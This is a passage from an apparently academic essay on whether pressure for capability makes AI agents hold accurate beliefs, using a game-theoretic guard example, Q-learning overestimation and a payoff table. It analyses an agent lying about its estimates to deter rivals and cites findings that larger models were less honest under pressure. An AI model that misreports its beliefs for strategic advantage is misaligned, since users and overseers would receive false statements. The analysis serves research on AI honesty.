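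Defenders of the argument can reply that capable agents face many tasks, and a belief that helps in one may hurt in another. For example, the same estimate might also guide the guard in places where rivals can't recognise it and always attack. The accurate guard scores higher there, so by the earlier calculation the mistaken guard scores higher overall only if rivals recognise it in more than half of its tasks. Training on a wider range of tasks therefore favours accuracy if rivals can't recognise the agent in enough of the new tasks.

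This reply has two weaknesses. Wider training doesn't help if the other agents in the new tasks reward the same error, as might happen to a system that spends most of its time negotiating. A capable agent might also learn separate estimates for separate situations and overrate fighting only when rivals can recognise that it does so, which would keep the strategic benefit without harming its decisions elsewhere.

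The argument that pressure for capability produces accurate beliefs is therefore strongest for beliefs that guide many different decisions and that no other agent responds to. It is much weaker for an agent's beliefs about its own prospects in a conflict or negotiation, because other agents have reason to care what it believes.

### What overestimation in reinforcement learning can show

Deep Q-networks played many Atari games well despite overestimating action values. Their learning rule produces this error whether or not it helps the agent. We would expect to see it in these games even if false beliefs never helped any agent, so the overestimation should hardly change our view of whether they do.

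The success of better estimators is only weak evidence that pressure for capability produces accurate beliefs. A double estimator can remove an error in a single-player game because the error has no strategic benefit there. It would work just as well in that game even if false beliefs helped agents in every market and negotiation. The results support the narrower claim that developers can often find and fix an error that lowers scores.

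The pricing experiments have competitors that adapt, but the training doesn't select programs for how their false beliefs affect those competitors. Evidence would be more informative if it came from agents that can recognise one another and that developers select by the resulting payoffs.

### Commitment and misreporting as substitutes

An agent may be able to get the benefits of a false belief without holding it. Rivals avoid the mistaken guard because it will fight, and an accurate guard could deter them too by committing to fight. For example, it could run code that rivals can inspect and that it can't change during the game. It would still know that fighting earns 0, but would keep its 2 points because no rival that had read the code would attack.

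Alternatively, the guard could lie. It could announce that it values fighting at 1.5 and retreat if a rival attacked anyway.

The table compares these options when 60 per cent of rivals receive and believe the guard's message and the other 40 per cent attack. The message can be a visible false belief, a commitment or a lie.

| Guard | Points against rivals that believe the message | Points against the others | Average |
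|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, sends no message | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Holds the false belief | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Accurate, commits to fight every attacker | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Accurate, commits to fight only rivals that have read the commitment | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Accurate, lies about its estimate | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

An agent that can commit or lie successfully therefore never needs a false belief to obtain this advantage. Accurate agents may do better, because they can fight, or threaten to fight, only where it helps them. This is a serious objection to the idea that capable agents will need false beliefs.

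But each substitute works only under certain conditions. The selective commitment requires the guard to tell which rivals have read it. Otherwise a rival could read the commitment, pretend that it hadn't, and attack safely. A guard that can't tell has to commit to fighting everyone, which earns the same as the false belief. Selection then doesn't favor the accurate guard, and if setting up the commitment reduces its score by 0.1 points, the mistaken guard does better, scoring 1.2 to the accurate guard's 1.1.

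Lying stops working once it is common, as with the firm that only pretended to misjudge demand. A rival that attacks gains 1 point if the guard retreats and loses 1 if the guard fights, so it should stay away only if at least half of the guards that claim they will fight would actually do so. Other rivals could also identify a liar after seeing it retreat once.

The agent also has to be able to use the substitutes. A simple Q-learning guard can't send messages or sign contracts, and it fights only if fighting has the highest value in its table. Training can make the guard fight reliably by preserving a false estimate, but it can't enable the guard to make a public promise. A language-model agent can write messages, and its developers could let it publish code or make binding agreements. The objection becomes stronger as agents gain these abilities, provided training produces the substitute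 before the false belief becomes established.

If capable agents misreport what they believe, their beliefs could still be accurate, but users would receive false statements. The MASK results described earlier fit this possibility, since larger models were more accurate but less honest under pressure. However, some of the models may have treated the scenarios as fiction.

Tools that let outsiders read an agent's internal estimates would make lying harder. They could also make a false belief more advantageous, because rivals with the same tools would recognise it more often. In the guard's game, such tools could raise the recognition rate above one half, the threshold the mistaken guard needs to win. Whether an accurate guard could still do as well would then depend on whether rivals could verify a commitment as easily as they could read a belief.
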